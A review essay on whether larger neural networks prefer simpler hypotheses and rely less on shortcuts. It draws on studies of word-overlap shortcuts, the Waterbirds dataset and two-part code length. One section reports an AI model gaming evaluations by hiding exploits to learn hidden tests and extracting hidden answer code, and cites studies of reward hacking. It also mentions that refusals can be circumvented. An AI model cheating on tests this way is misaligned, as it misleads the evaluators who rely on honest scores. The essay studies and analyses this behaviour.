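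One weakness of the test is that it deliberately departs from the clean case, in which the context shows no sign of the extra waves and the simple continuation would nearly always win. To make the outcome less certain, the researchers added noise and a faint preview of the extra waves to the context, and they phased out both as the gap grew. At the largest gaps they also made the extra waves stronger, so that every model would end up near a 100% win rate. At a gap of zero, the continuations are identical, so the win rate is 50% by construction. The ends of the curve therefore can't show how model size affects the preference, and the middle depends partly on how the researchers set the preview.

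The other weakness seems to me more serious, and it would remain even with a cleaner design. The context comes from a line or a wave, and the simple continuation is the one that line or wave produces, so a model that is only better at forecasting will choose it more often. Separating forecasting skill from a simplicity bias would require trials in which the complex continuation is correct about half the time and the correct one can't be predicted from the context. A good forecaster without the bias would split its probability evenly, while a model with the bias would still favour the simple continuation.

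The test also concerns choices that a model makes in context, with its parameters fixed, whereas fine-tuning chooses a hypothesis by changing the parameters. Preferences in the two settings may well be correlated, but a win rate in context is only indirect evidence about which rule a larger network would learn from labelled bird pictures.

### The Simplicity Bias Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) states the Simplicity Bias Hypothesis that deep networks tend to find simple ways of fitting their training data, and "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". The paper offers this as one of several reasons why networks with different designs and training data come to represent things in similar ways. A network with a billion parameters could use many different representations, and the bias would explain why it doesn't adopt an overly complicated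 one.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that deep networks are biased toward simple solutions and that this bias is stronger in larger models. For the first claim, it cites a good deal of earlier work, including the tests on GPT-3. For the second, it gives a schematic drawing in which larger models cover more of the possible solutions and a simplicity bias draws them to the same small region. Its experiments measure how similar models' representations are, but not how complex they are. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more like one another's. A stronger simplicity bias would explain this, but so would the paper's other two explanations, which don't involve simplicity. A representation that has to serve more tasks has fewer forms it can take, and larger models may be better at finding the best one.

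Goldblum and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Huh and others on the *effective rank* of a network's features, which is roughly the number of independent directions the features use. According to their summary, networks are biased toward low effective rank, and the bias increases with depth. This is a measured trend, but it is a trend in the number of layers, not in parameters generally. Effective rank is also a linear-algebra measure, and a network whose features occupy few directions may still compute a function with a long description.

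### The argument from double descent

An older argument reaches the same conclusion without measuring complexity. Evan Hubinger's forum post *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) starts from *double descent*, a pattern researchers sometimes find when they train larger and larger networks on a fixed dataset. Error on new data falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak lies near the size at which a network can first fit every training example. Past that size all the networks have zero training error, so the larger ones must do better because of which of the many perfect fits the training process selects. If that process roughly favors simplicity, larger networks must have simpler fits.

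Hubinger thinks larger networks are simpler in their "essential complexity", which would leave out the noise in trained weights, but he has no measure of it. Larger networks have more parameters, and he doubts that even their Kolmogorov complexity is lower, because trained weights contain a lot of noise. Yu and colleagues tried something similar by examining how far one can compress the attention matrices in Chronos models of different sizes. They concluded that the larger matrices mainly add redundancy.

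The argument's weak point is its assumption that larger models' preference is for simplicity. In a footnote, Hubinger reasons that if two hypotheses fit equally well and one generalizes better, then by Occam's razor it must be the simpler one. This assumes a link between simplicity and generalization for which Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem. Without an independent measure of simplicity, the argument shows that larger networks have a better bias for the data in question, but not whether they would prefer a simple shortcut.

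Another reader of the post objected that double descent shows up only when training goes on far longer than necessary, and disappears if training stops when the error on held-out data stops improving. A second pointed out that people use "simple" to mean both smooth and short to describe, which are different properties. A tall square wave isn't smooth but has a short description, while a random walk has a long one. A third gave a more modest interpretation of the same facts. With the dataset fixed, a larger network can fit more hypotheses to the same information, so its bias has more influence on which one it learns. On this reading, the bias matters more in larger networks but doesn't favor simplicity any more strongly.

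The argument also applies only to networks that fit their training data perfectly. Hubinger says that without a perfect fit, larger models can certainly be more complex than smaller ones. Language models in pretraining don't come near zero error, since the next word of a text is rarely certain. The argument is more applicable to fine-tuning on a small dataset, because a large network can often fit the data exactly.

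### Changing the preference without changing the size

The preference for simpler hypotheses is quite easy to alter in a network of a given size, which suggests that it doesn't come with size. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed only the *activation function*, the small non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice is the ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They replaced it with a flexible curve and adjusted its shape using two nested loops. The inner loop trained a fresh network with the current curve, and the outer loop changed the curve so that the trained networks did better on held-out data.

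One study measured complexity by *total variation*, the sum of all the rises and falls in a network's output along a straight line between two training examples. On image classification, the activation functions that worked best either resembled the usual ones or did no better than them, so the ordinary simplicity bias seems well suited to images. On tabular data, and when a network had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, other activation functions gave higher accuracy, and the networks often learned more complex functions.

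Teney and colleagues also tested the kind of digit-and-photograph images that Shah and colleagues used, and a network with ReLUs again relied on the digit alone. When they adjusted the activation function to favour photographs, the same kind of network, trained by the same method, relied partly on the photographs. With enough training, though, it came to rely mainly on the digits again. So the preference depends partly on the activation function, and the course of training affects it too. Marty and colleagues attribute simplicity bias to the training algorithm, whereas Teney and colleagues conclude that it depends on design choices and isn't an inevitable effect of gradient descent. Goldblum and colleagues lean toward Teney's view, pointing out that networks can generalize well even when trained without gradients.

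Teney and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that a network's width changes its capacity but not its inductive bias. This agrees with the flat column for untrained GPT-2. However, they tested only simple fully connected networks without pretraining, so the result doesn't cover the large pretrained models in the claim.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, study CLIP, a set of image models that OpenAI pretrained to match pictures with captions. They split pictures into low-frequency components, meaning gradual changes across the image, and high-frequency ones, such as fine texture. They then blended one component at a time from one picture toward another and recorded how much the model's output changed. They measure simplicity bias as the model's sensitivity to low frequencies divided by its sensitivity to high frequencies.

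After fine-tuning, the ratio was 1.59 for the version with a 50-layer ResNet and 0.57 for the version with a 101-layer ResNet. The deeper network therefore had a weaker simplicity bias, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. This is only one pair of models, so I wouldn't put much weight on it as a trend. But making the activation functions in the 50-layer network smoother raised its ratio from 1.59 to as much as 2.42 without changing its size. A third model, a vision transformer, had a ratio of 3.18. In these figures, design affects the ratio at least as much as size does.

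Larger Chronos models can show a stronger simplicity bias while larger CLIP models show a weaker one because the two studies measure complexity differently. Yu and colleagues count bits, and a fast wave takes no more bits to specify than a slow one, since each is one choice from a list of frequencies. By total variation, a fast wave is far more complex than a slow one of the same height, because the output rises and falls more often. A network that used only a few fast waves would look simple in one study and complex in the other. "Larger models prefer simpler hypotheses" is therefore several claims, one for each measure of complexity, and evidence for one doesn't automatically support the others.

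### Simple, or only common?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, suggest that the real bias may be toward patterns that occur "in training data disproportionately often". Patterns that are easy to describe may simply be more common in the data, because of nature or the way people collect it. This possibility, which they don't test, would undercut most of the tests above.

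A preference for simple patterns is hard to separate from a preference for common ones, because the two so often predict the same thing. Biderman and colleagues mention work in which language models' predictions early in training follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. This progression seems to go from simple to complex, but it also goes from common to rare, because a pair of words can't occur more often than either of its words. Simplicity and frequency also overlap in the GPT-3 test, where the even numbers and the squares have very short trees and people often write them out.

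Untrained GPT-2 is the only case here that frequency can't explain, because a network with random parameters has seen no data. It prefers repetition only very slightly, and this preference doesn't grow with model size until after pretraining, when frequency might explain the growth.

Sequences for which the two explanations predict different results would help settle the question. The formula (i // 2) × (i + 2), where // is integer division, gives 0, 0, 4, 5, 12, 14. It has a short tree, but presumably few people have ever written the sequence down. The digits of π appear all over the internet, but no tree in that language produces them. After allowing for how quickly larger models pick up any rule, a greater gain on sequences of the first kind would mean that they prefer short formulas, and a greater gain on the second kind would mean that they prefer what is familiar.

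The second result would not make description length useless for predicting which rule a model will learn. An efficient code gives common patterns short code words, so in a code fitted to the pretraining data, common patterns are simple even if their descriptions are long in a language of trees or pixels. Frequency and simplicity are competing explanations only if the researcher fixes the description language in advance.

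## Evidence that larger pretrained models rely less on shortcuts

Testing for a general preference for simplicity requires choosing a description language. Testing whether networks rely on a particular shortcut is easier, because researchers can name the shortcut in advance and collect examples where it gives the wrong answer. Several groups have done this with pretrained networks of different sizes, and most found that the larger networks got more of those examples right. But the effect appears only under some conditions, and on some tasks it is small.

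### Word overlap in three language tasks

Bandel and colleagues studied one shortcut, relying on the words two texts share, in natural language inference, paraphrase recognition, and deciding whether a passage answers a question. In natural language inference, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In the training data, it usually does when the sentences share most of their words, so a network can do well by comparing words. But "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", although the words are the same.

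They fine-tuned the smaller "base" and the "large" versions of three families of language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) on standard datasets, then tested them on pairs with high word overlap. Overlap gives the wrong answer on about half of these pairs. The table shows the percentage of these misleading pairs that each model got right after one pass through the training data and after six. Each figure is the median of six training runs.

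| Task | Family | One pass: base | One pass: large | Six passes: base | Six passes: large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | BERT | 3.6 | 27.6 | 43.5 | 68.0 |
| Inference | RoBERTa | 9.7 | 81.4 | 76.8 | 92.4 |
| Paraphrase | RoBERTa | 9.3 | 19.0 | 21.9 | 23.9 |
| Paraphrase | ELECTRA | 17.5 | 23.9 | 35.1 | 42.0 |
| Answerable or not | ELECTRA | 53.7 | 71.4 | 54.6 | 72.3 |

The large version did better in all ten comparisons, though this advantage can be almost invisible in ordinary test scores. After one pass through the training data, large RoBERTa beat base RoBERTa by 1.9 points on ordinary inference pairs and by 71.7 points on misleading ones. On paraphrases, however, even the best model got most of the misleading pairs wrong.

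Bandel and colleagues score each model by the gap between its accuracy on pairs where overlap helps and on pairs where it misleads. By this score, the base version does better in two of the four paraphrase comparisons, because the large version improved more on the helpful pairs than on the misleading ones. A weak model can also score well. After six passes, base BERT had a gap of only 18.5 points, but it got 62.0% of the helpful pairs and 43.5% of the misleading ones right, about 53% overall, which is hardly better than guessing. It had mostly dropped the shortcut without learning a good replacement. Large BERT had a similar gap, 14.6 points, but got about 75% right overall.

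### Size, pretraining and the wrong background

Pham and colleagues studied images as well as text, varying a network's depth or width while keeping the training settings the same. They used four tasks, each with a known shortcut: Waterbirds, two tasks on celebrity photographs, and an inference task in which words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. In the inference data, only 1,483 of 205,357 training pairs contain a negation word and have a second sentence that follows from the first.

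Worst-group error fell steadily on Waterbirds and the inference task as the pretrained networks grew. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Size made no significant difference on the two celebrity tasks. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size on any of the four tasks.

Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, also varied the pretraining data. They compared four network designs, each in three sizes, after pretraining on 1.3 million or 12.8 million images. DeiT-III and Swin are transformers, while BiT and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which build up their features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. After fine-tuning on Waterbirds, every network classified all its training pictures correctly, including the counterexamples, but test accuracy on each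 network's worst combination of bird and background differed widely.

| Design | 1.3M images: small | 1.3M: medium | 1.3M: large | 12.8M images: small | 12.8M: medium | 12.8M: large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 65.1 | 69.8 | 69.6 | 76.2 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Swin | 50.7 | 62.5 | 61.7 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 87.5 |
| BiT | 63.5 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 75.1 | 77.5 | 80.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 63.2 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.6 | 74.2 | 76.7 |

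With 12.8 million pretraining images, accuracy rose with size in all four designs. With 1.3 million, the largest network did slightly or clearly worse than the medium one in all four. In an earlier version of the study, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) found the same plateau in another transformer family pretrained on the smaller collection, where average accuracy rose with size but accuracy on the worst combination didn't.

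Pretraining data also made more difference than network size. For the largest networks, switching to the larger collection added 10.6 to 25.8 points, whereas going from the smallest to the largest network on that collection added 5.4 to 9.0. The larger collection also has many more categories, so finer labels may account for some of the gain. Developers usually increase size and pretraining data together, so comparing base BERT with large RoBERTa, for instance, mixes the effects of both.

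Accuracy on rare combinations measures reliance on the background only indirectly, since a weak network may just be bad at recognizing birds. Ghosal and Li therefore pasted each of 11,788 birds onto both a water and a land background. When a network got a bird right, they checked whether its answer stayed the same on the other background. Among vision transformers pretrained on the larger collection, the answer stayed the same for 77.6% of those birds with the tiny version (5.6 million parameters), 93.3% with the small one and 93.9% with the base one (86 million). The larger networks depended less on the background, though nearly all of the improvement was between tiny and small.

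### What the frozen features offer

A larger network might do better because pretraining gave it good features for birds, or because fine-tuning improves its features more. To find out which, Ghosal and Li froze the pretrained networks and trained only a linear classifier on their features, a method called *linear probing*. The table compares accuracy on the worst combination with and without freezing, for networks pretrained on the larger collection.

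| Network | Frozen features | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, tiny | 0.1 | 71.7 |
| Vision transformer, small | 35.9 | 85.5 |
| Vision transformer, base | 68.3 | 89.3 |
| BiT, small | 62.1 | 75.1 |
| BiT, medium | 64.9 | 77.5 |
| BiT, large | 68.3 | 80.5 |

Ghosal and Li conclude that strong pretrained features aren't enough for robustness. Fine-tuning the whole network added at least 12 points in every case. But results with frozen features also improve clearly with model size, and in the transformers they improve far more steeply than results after fine-tuning. So even before fine-tuning, a linear classifier could separate the birds more reliably using the larger networks' representations.

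Accuracy on the *training* pictures shows that the frozen networks failed in different ways. On the worst combination, the classifier on the tiny transformer's features got only 13.2% of the training pictures right, so it couldn't fit the counterexamples. The classifier on BiT's features got at least 98% right but still did poorly on new pictures, which suggests that it had memorized many of the counterexamples.

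A probe can fail even when the features contain information about the bird. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that linear classifiers become more robust to shortcuts if researchers first whiten the features, transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount. Whitening adds no information, so the probe may have failed because the background was a stronger signal than the bird's type in the original features.

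### A few hundred counterexamples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, attributed the advantage of pretraining to counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. They trained networks on 393,000 inference pairs and tested them on HANS, a set built to mislead networks that rely on word overlap. A version of BERT trained from scratch scored 49.9%, about chance, while the pretrained base version scored 62.5% and the large one 71.4%. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 74.1% in the base version and 77.1% in the large one.

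The training data contained 727 pairs like the misleading ones in HANS, in which the first sentence contains every word of the second but doesn't imply it. To test whether these pairs mattered, Tu and colleagues removed pairs without an implication from the training data, starting with those whose words overlapped most. Accuracy on HANS fell sharply, but removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference. After they removed 6.4% of the training data in order of overlap, most pretrained models did no better than networks without pretraining. RoBERTa's large version held up slightly better than the rest. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps networks generalize from a few examples of a pattern but doesn't let them extrapolate to patterns missing from the training data.

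Their results for paraphrases agree with this. The paraphrase training set has only 247 counterexamples in 364,000 pairs, and on the misleading test pairs the pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6%, while BERT trained from scratch scored 40.6%. The counterexamples are also harder to learn from. When the researchers trained directly on misleading pairs, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but had trouble reaching 90% on paraphrases, even with 11,990 examples. The paraphrase sentences are about twice as long, and the differences between them are subtler. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore depends on the pattern, which probably explains why size helped much less with paraphrases in Bandel and colleagues' tests.

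Training on related datasets can help a model learn more from the same counterexamples. When Tu and colleagues trained base BERT on several related datasets together, its score on the misleading paraphrases rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. The score fell to 38.2% when they removed 228 counterexamples from the paraphrase data, but only to 44.3% when they removed 228 random examples.

Ghosal and Li ran a similar experiment with images, reducing the number of images in Waterbirds while keeping the proportions of its groups the same. At a tenth of the original size, the dataset had 480 images, including 5 waterbirds on land and 20 landbirds on water. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 82.5% to 60.6% for the largest DeiT-III and from 76.2% to 54.9% for the smallest. Both changes are in the direction the two-part code would predict. The larger DeiT-III kept its lead at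 every dataset size, but among the BiT networks the medium version did best on both reduced datasets.

Bandel and colleagues speculate that larger networks learn more from the same few counterexamples because pretraining has already made them better at rare patterns. They used a group of language models to rank 3,000 unseen sentences by probability, then measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that a network is choosing among. On probable sentences, large BERT's perplexity was 2.4 and base BERT's was 2.5. On improbable ones, it was 9.5 against 11.2. The difference between large and base RoBERTa was also small on probable sentences (2.2 against 2.4) and much larger on improbable ones (9.4 against 14.1).

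So the larger versions' advantage before fine-tuning is mostly with unusual text. This fits the speculation but doesn't prove it, because an improbable sentence isn't a counterexample to a shortcut, and nobody varied the models' skill with rare sentences to test the effect. The flat results for networks trained from scratch seem to me better evidence that pretraining matters, though they don't show which part of it matters.

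### When larger models do worse

Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models relied more on the background, but they enlarged only the classifier and gave the rare combinations extra weight. Without this extra weight, their models did badly on the worst combination at every size. When Pham and colleagues also enlarged only the classifier, the error on the worst combination in Waterbirds stayed around 50% once the classifier had more than 1,000 random features. The improvement they found came from enlarging the pretrained network.

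To see when size does harm, Sagawa and colleagues made an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples. Each had 100 numbers that reflected the true label and 100 much less noisy numbers that reflected a shortcut, which agreed with the label 90% of the time. A model too small to fit all the data had the lowest error on the worst group, 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at about 55%. But large models did best when the researchers either replaced the shortcut's signal with noise or made the groups the same size.

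Larger size therefore hurt only when the shortcut was both reliable and a cleaner signal than the intended feature. A larger pretrained network could represent the bird itself clearly enough that the shortcut is no longer the cleaner signal. This would reconcile the two sets of results, but neither study tested it.

Shortcuts in a prompt give a different kind of contrary result. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave language models four labelled examples of a task such as judging whether a film review is positive. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut," to every example with one of the labels. Then they added the same trigger to test texts with a different label, so a model relying on the trigger would get them wrong.

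With the trigger sentence, accuracy on one set of reviews fell from 96.0% to 62.3% for the 13-billion-parameter version of the OPT language model, and from 90.1% to 68.3% for the 1.3-billion version. Across four datasets and both triggers, the larger model lost more accuracy in six of eight comparisons and ended with lower accuracy in five. One exception was product reviews with the trigger sentence, where the larger model lost 34.6 points and the smaller one 49.8. Comparing drops also makes models with low initial accuracy look more robust, because they have less accuracy to lose. The smallest GPT-2, for example, scored about 50% before the researchers added any trigger.

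The prompts in these tests contained no counterexamples, because the trigger appeared with only one label. The results are therefore consistent with Tu and colleagues' finding that pretrained models also fail when counterexamples are too scarce. The tests also suggest that larger models pick up such a pattern more readily. Even one trigger among eight examples lowered accuracy, and by a larger amount than four triggers did.

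*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result from McKenzie and colleagues (2023). Models saw examples that were correctly labelled but misleading, then had to say whether a bet was worth taking given its expected value. As training computation increased, accuracy fell from about chance to below it.

### Newer models and the defensible version of the finding

The models in most of these studies are small by current standards, and Bandel and colleagues note that their experiments were about two years old at publication. More recent work shows that shortcuts persist in much larger models, but it rarely isolates the effect of size. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on 124 real-world shortcuts and found that even state-of-the-art models often relied on them. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models associate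 sentence structures with subject areas, and that people can exploit this to get around a model's refusals. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are speculative because the researchers couldn't confirm what those models had trained on. The paper didn't test reasoning models.

The recent studies that vary model size give mixed results. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data containing shortcuts. On one instruction-following task with a high proportion of spurious data, the ranking of the models depended on the training method. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, scores fell with size, from 33.8% to 33.4% to 31.4%. With DPO, which learns from preferences between answers, they rose from 35.8% to 37.2% to 38.2%. With KTO, a related method, the smallest model scored highest and the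 middle one lowest. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained models on synthetic facts and found that stronger spurious correlations made their answers less accurate at every model size.

The evidence supports the claim that, among models with the same broad pretraining, larger ones usually rely less on a crude shortcut after fine-tuning on data with enough counterexamples to it. It doesn't support the claim that larger models avoid shortcuts in general, and we can infer little from it about shortcuts that researchers haven't thought to test for.

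### Shortcuts that only a capable model can take

Some shortcuts are too hard for a weak model to use. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, ran into such shortcuts in June when it tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. The test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

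METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used for grading. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The model's estimated time horizon depended greatly on how METR scored these attempts.

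| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, and it cautions that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. So the post is good evidence that a capable model can exploit a test, but it can't show how cheating changes with model size.

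Extracting the expected answer resembles a shortcut because it lets the model earn the score without doing the intended work, and it would stop working if METR closed the loophole. The comparison is an analogy, since a shortcut strictly relies on cues in training data and METR observed the model only during evaluation. Unlike counting shared words, this strategy requires a good understanding of software. Its description in terms of raw characters would be very long, but it might be short for a model that already knows how tests and source code work.

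In studies that compare several models, the more capable ones don't always cheat more. *SpecBench* (2026) scores coding agents' programs on tests the agents can see and on other uses that the specification implies. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models but never disappeared. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that more capable Anthropic reasoning models cheated less, but that OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at a higher rate on ambiguous problems.

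*EvilGenie* raises another possibility, that models cheat as much as before but on harder tasks. Newer models would then look more honest on a fixed benchmark as its tasks became easy for them. Results from *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested eight models on twenty tasks, fit this idea. More models tended to cheat on the tasks where scores varied most between attempts, which the researchers treat as a sign that a task was near the limit of the models' ability. The two tasks with no observed cheating were among those where scores varied least.

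Training can also change how often a model cheats, even if its size stays the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, declines to infer an effect of scale from comparisons between different models. But it reports a benchmark in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Rewarding the model for its score may have taught it to look for other ways of getting that score and made it better at finding them.

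## Complexity measured relative to a learned representation

The length of a rule depends on what the model already knows, whether the rule identifies birds or extracts hidden test answers. Over raw pixels, "mostly blue" is a short program that adds up a picture's blue values and compares the sum with the red and green sums. A program for "water bird" has to recognize pelicans, gulls and mallards in any pose and at any distance, and nobody knows how to write a short one.

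### What it costs to name a feature

Suppose pretraining has given a network 4,096 detectors, including one for "mostly blue" and one for "water bird". Stating a rule that uses one detector only requires giving its position in the list, which takes 12 bits for any detector because 4,096 = 2^12. The "mostly blue" and "water bird" rules are therefore equally long, even though the "water bird" rule may have been thousands of bits longer when written in terms of pixels.

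Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, do this sum for a real model. They study sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. One autoencoder for GPT-2 has a list of 25,000 features, of which 65 are active for a typical token. Naming an active feature takes 14.6 bits and giving its strength takes another 7, so a token needs about 1,405 bits. Sending the network's 768 activations directly, at the same precision, would take 5,376. (The comparison flatters the feature list a little, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance.)

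The figure of 12 bits assumes a code that gives all detectors names of the same length. A code can instead give more probable detectors shorter names, so that a detector with probability p gets a name of −log₂ p bits. If "mostly blue" has probability 1/16 and "water bird" has a probability of about one in a million, their names take 4 and about 20 bits. The shortcut is then simpler again, but by only about 16 bits.

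Learned representations probably favour some features over others. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) finds that when networks compute several features for separate purposes, their internal representations favour the simpler features and the ones learned earlier. So a shortcut could still have a shorter description in terms of the learned representation, even in a network that detects the intended feature well.

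A rule also gets shorter as more concepts become available to express it. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that writes programs to solve tasks and, between rounds, adds reusable pieces of them to a library. When it searches for new programs, it prefers those with a short description "in the current language", which includes the library. *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022) applies this kind of library learning to patterns on a board. One learned function expressed the same concept as the phrase "U shape" in people's descriptions. Boards with shorter human descriptions also tended to have shorter programs, but the correlation was significant only when the programs could use the library.

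None of these counts includes the bits needed to describe the list of detectors, and describing a list of 4,096 might take millions. DreamCoder does account for the size of its library, by favoring libraries with short descriptions. But a prediction of what a network learns in fine-tuning should leave the list out, because pretraining has already produced the detectors and every hypothesis that fine-tuning might reach can use them without describing them again. This measure is the conditional complexity K(h | R), where R is the set of detectors.

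### Bits for the rule and bits per label

A real network doesn't look up its detectors by number, so the 12 bits are an idealization. Marty and colleagues (2026) replace them with the description length of a hypothesis for a particular learner, and propose that the learner chooses the hypothesis h that minimizes

L(h) + N × D(h).

Here L(h) is that description length, N is the number of training examples, and D(h) is the number of extra bits per label that h needs compared with the best possible predictor. The original second term counts all the bits needed for each label, but the bits due to unavoidable noise are the same for every hypothesis, so subtracting them doesn't change which one is selected. The expression is a two-part code, in which the learner uses L(h) bits once and D(h) extra bits for every label.

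Now take a shortcut s and an intended feature t. The learner prefers t when

L(t) + N × D(t) < L(s) + N × D(s).

Moving the terms with N to one side gives N × [D(s) − D(t)] > L(t) − L(s). If the shortcut is shorter but fits the labels less well, both differences are positive, and the learner switches to the intended feature at the *crossover size*

N* = [L(t) − L(s)] / [D(s) − D(t)].

This is the number of training examples at which the shortcut's mistakes have cost as much as its brevity saved.

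A network that follows the background and memorizes the exceptions doesn't shorten the total description. Listing which 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures are exceptions takes about 1,370 bits, the same as the label code needs under the background rule, so memorizing them only moves those bits from D to L.

The rule describes an ideal compressor, and no theorem guarantees that gradient descent behaves like one. The connection is closer for models that learn from examples in their prompt. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) show in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that the usual next-word training loss is equivalent to a prequential code, so minimizing that loss reduces both the error and the complexity of the model the network learns from its context. For fine-tuning, the case for the rule has to come from experiments.

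Experiments in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) support this kind of trade-off. The researchers trained small transformers on mixtures of synthetic tasks, such as guessing the proportions of coloured balls in an urn from a sequence of draws. A network could memorize the urns it had seen in training or learn a method that works for any urn. Memorizing gave lower loss on the training tasks but was more complex. The researchers estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing its code and data with several standard compressors and taking the smallest result.

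Their formula for when a network switches from the general method to memorizing is again a gap in complexity divided by a gap in loss, but they raise the ratio to a power above one because each further training step counts for less than the one before. If that power were 2, tripling the complexity gap would make the switch come nine times later. They fitted only three free numbers per setting, and the formula predicted the networks' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression. Because they fitted those numbers to some of the same networks, this is better evidence for the form of the trade-off than for any particular fitted value.

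### An invented example

In this made-up example, the intended feature takes 5,000 bits to describe before pretraining and the shortcut takes 500. Encoding each label takes 0.1 bits more with the shortcut, which is the difference if the shortcut is wrong on about 1.3% of examples and the intended feature is always right. The crossover size is (5,000 − 500) / 0.1 = 45,000 examples.

After pretraining, the intended feature takes 600 bits and the shortcut takes 300. The shortcut is still simpler, but only by 300 bits, and the crossover falls to 3,000 examples.

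Now suppose the pretrained model also prefers simplicity more strongly. We can represent this by multiplying L by a weight w, so that the learner minimizes w × L(h) + N × D(h). With w = 3, each extra bit of description divides a hypothesis's starting odds by eight instead of two, and the crossover size triples to 9,000 examples.

| Learner | Intended feature | Shortcut | Weight on L | Crossover size |
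|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | 5,000 bits | 500 bits | 1 | 45,000 |
| After pretraining | 600 bits | 300 bits | 1 | 3,000 |
| After pretraining, stronger preference | 600 bits | 300 bits | 3 | 9,000 |

On a dataset of 20,000 examples, the learner without pretraining uses the shortcut, which takes 500 + 2,000 = 2,500 bits, against 5,000 for the intended feature. The pretrained learner with the tripled weight uses the intended feature, which takes 1,800 bits, against 900 + 2,000 = 2,900 for the shortcut. So the learner with the stronger preference for simplicity avoids the shortcut. At any weight below 15, it would need fewer examples than the learner without pretraining to adopt the intended feature, because pretraining shrinks the gap in length between the two features by a factor of 15.

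Researchers disagree on whether the weight on complexity grows with model size. Yu and colleagues conclude from their time-series models that scaling up strengthens the preference for simpler hypotheses, though better forecasting could produce the same result. Wurgaft and colleagues found the reverse: as they widened part of their transformers, the fitted penalty on complexity fell exponentially and the networks memorized more. If large language models behaved like that, crossover sizes would fall with model size even without help from pretraining, and there would be no conflict to explain. But those transformers were small and learned only synthetic tasks, and a weaker penalty makes it easier to memorize exceptions as well as to learn intended features. The example doesn't depend on either result, because it only requires the weight to grow more slowly than the gap shrinks.

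### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the rule on images of handwritten digits, where the network had to decide whether the digit was 5 or more. They coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label in most images.

In their first scenario, the colour agrees with the label 75% of the time and the digit's shape always gives the right answer. Encoding a label using colour alone takes about 0.81 bits, hardly better than the 1 bit needed without it. But colour is very easy to learn, so the rule predicts that networks will use it on small datasets and switch to shape on larger ones.

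To estimate L, they trained a network on a version of the data in which they had shuffled every feature but one, so that only that feature carried any information. L is the prequential code length minus the code length of the labels under the final network, so a simple feature is one that a network learns from few examples. Exact prequential coding would require retraining after every example, so they retrained only at exponentially growing dataset sizes.

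To see what networks did, the researchers trained new ones on datasets of different sizes. They then shuffled one feature at a time across the test pictures and recorded how far each network's accuracy fell. The observed switch is the dataset size at which shuffling the digits starts to lower accuracy more than shuffling the colours.

They repeated the comparison while varying how reliable and how complex the features were. Making the colour less reliable made the switch happen earlier, as predicted, because each label then takes more bits to encode under the colour rule. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were close to equal.

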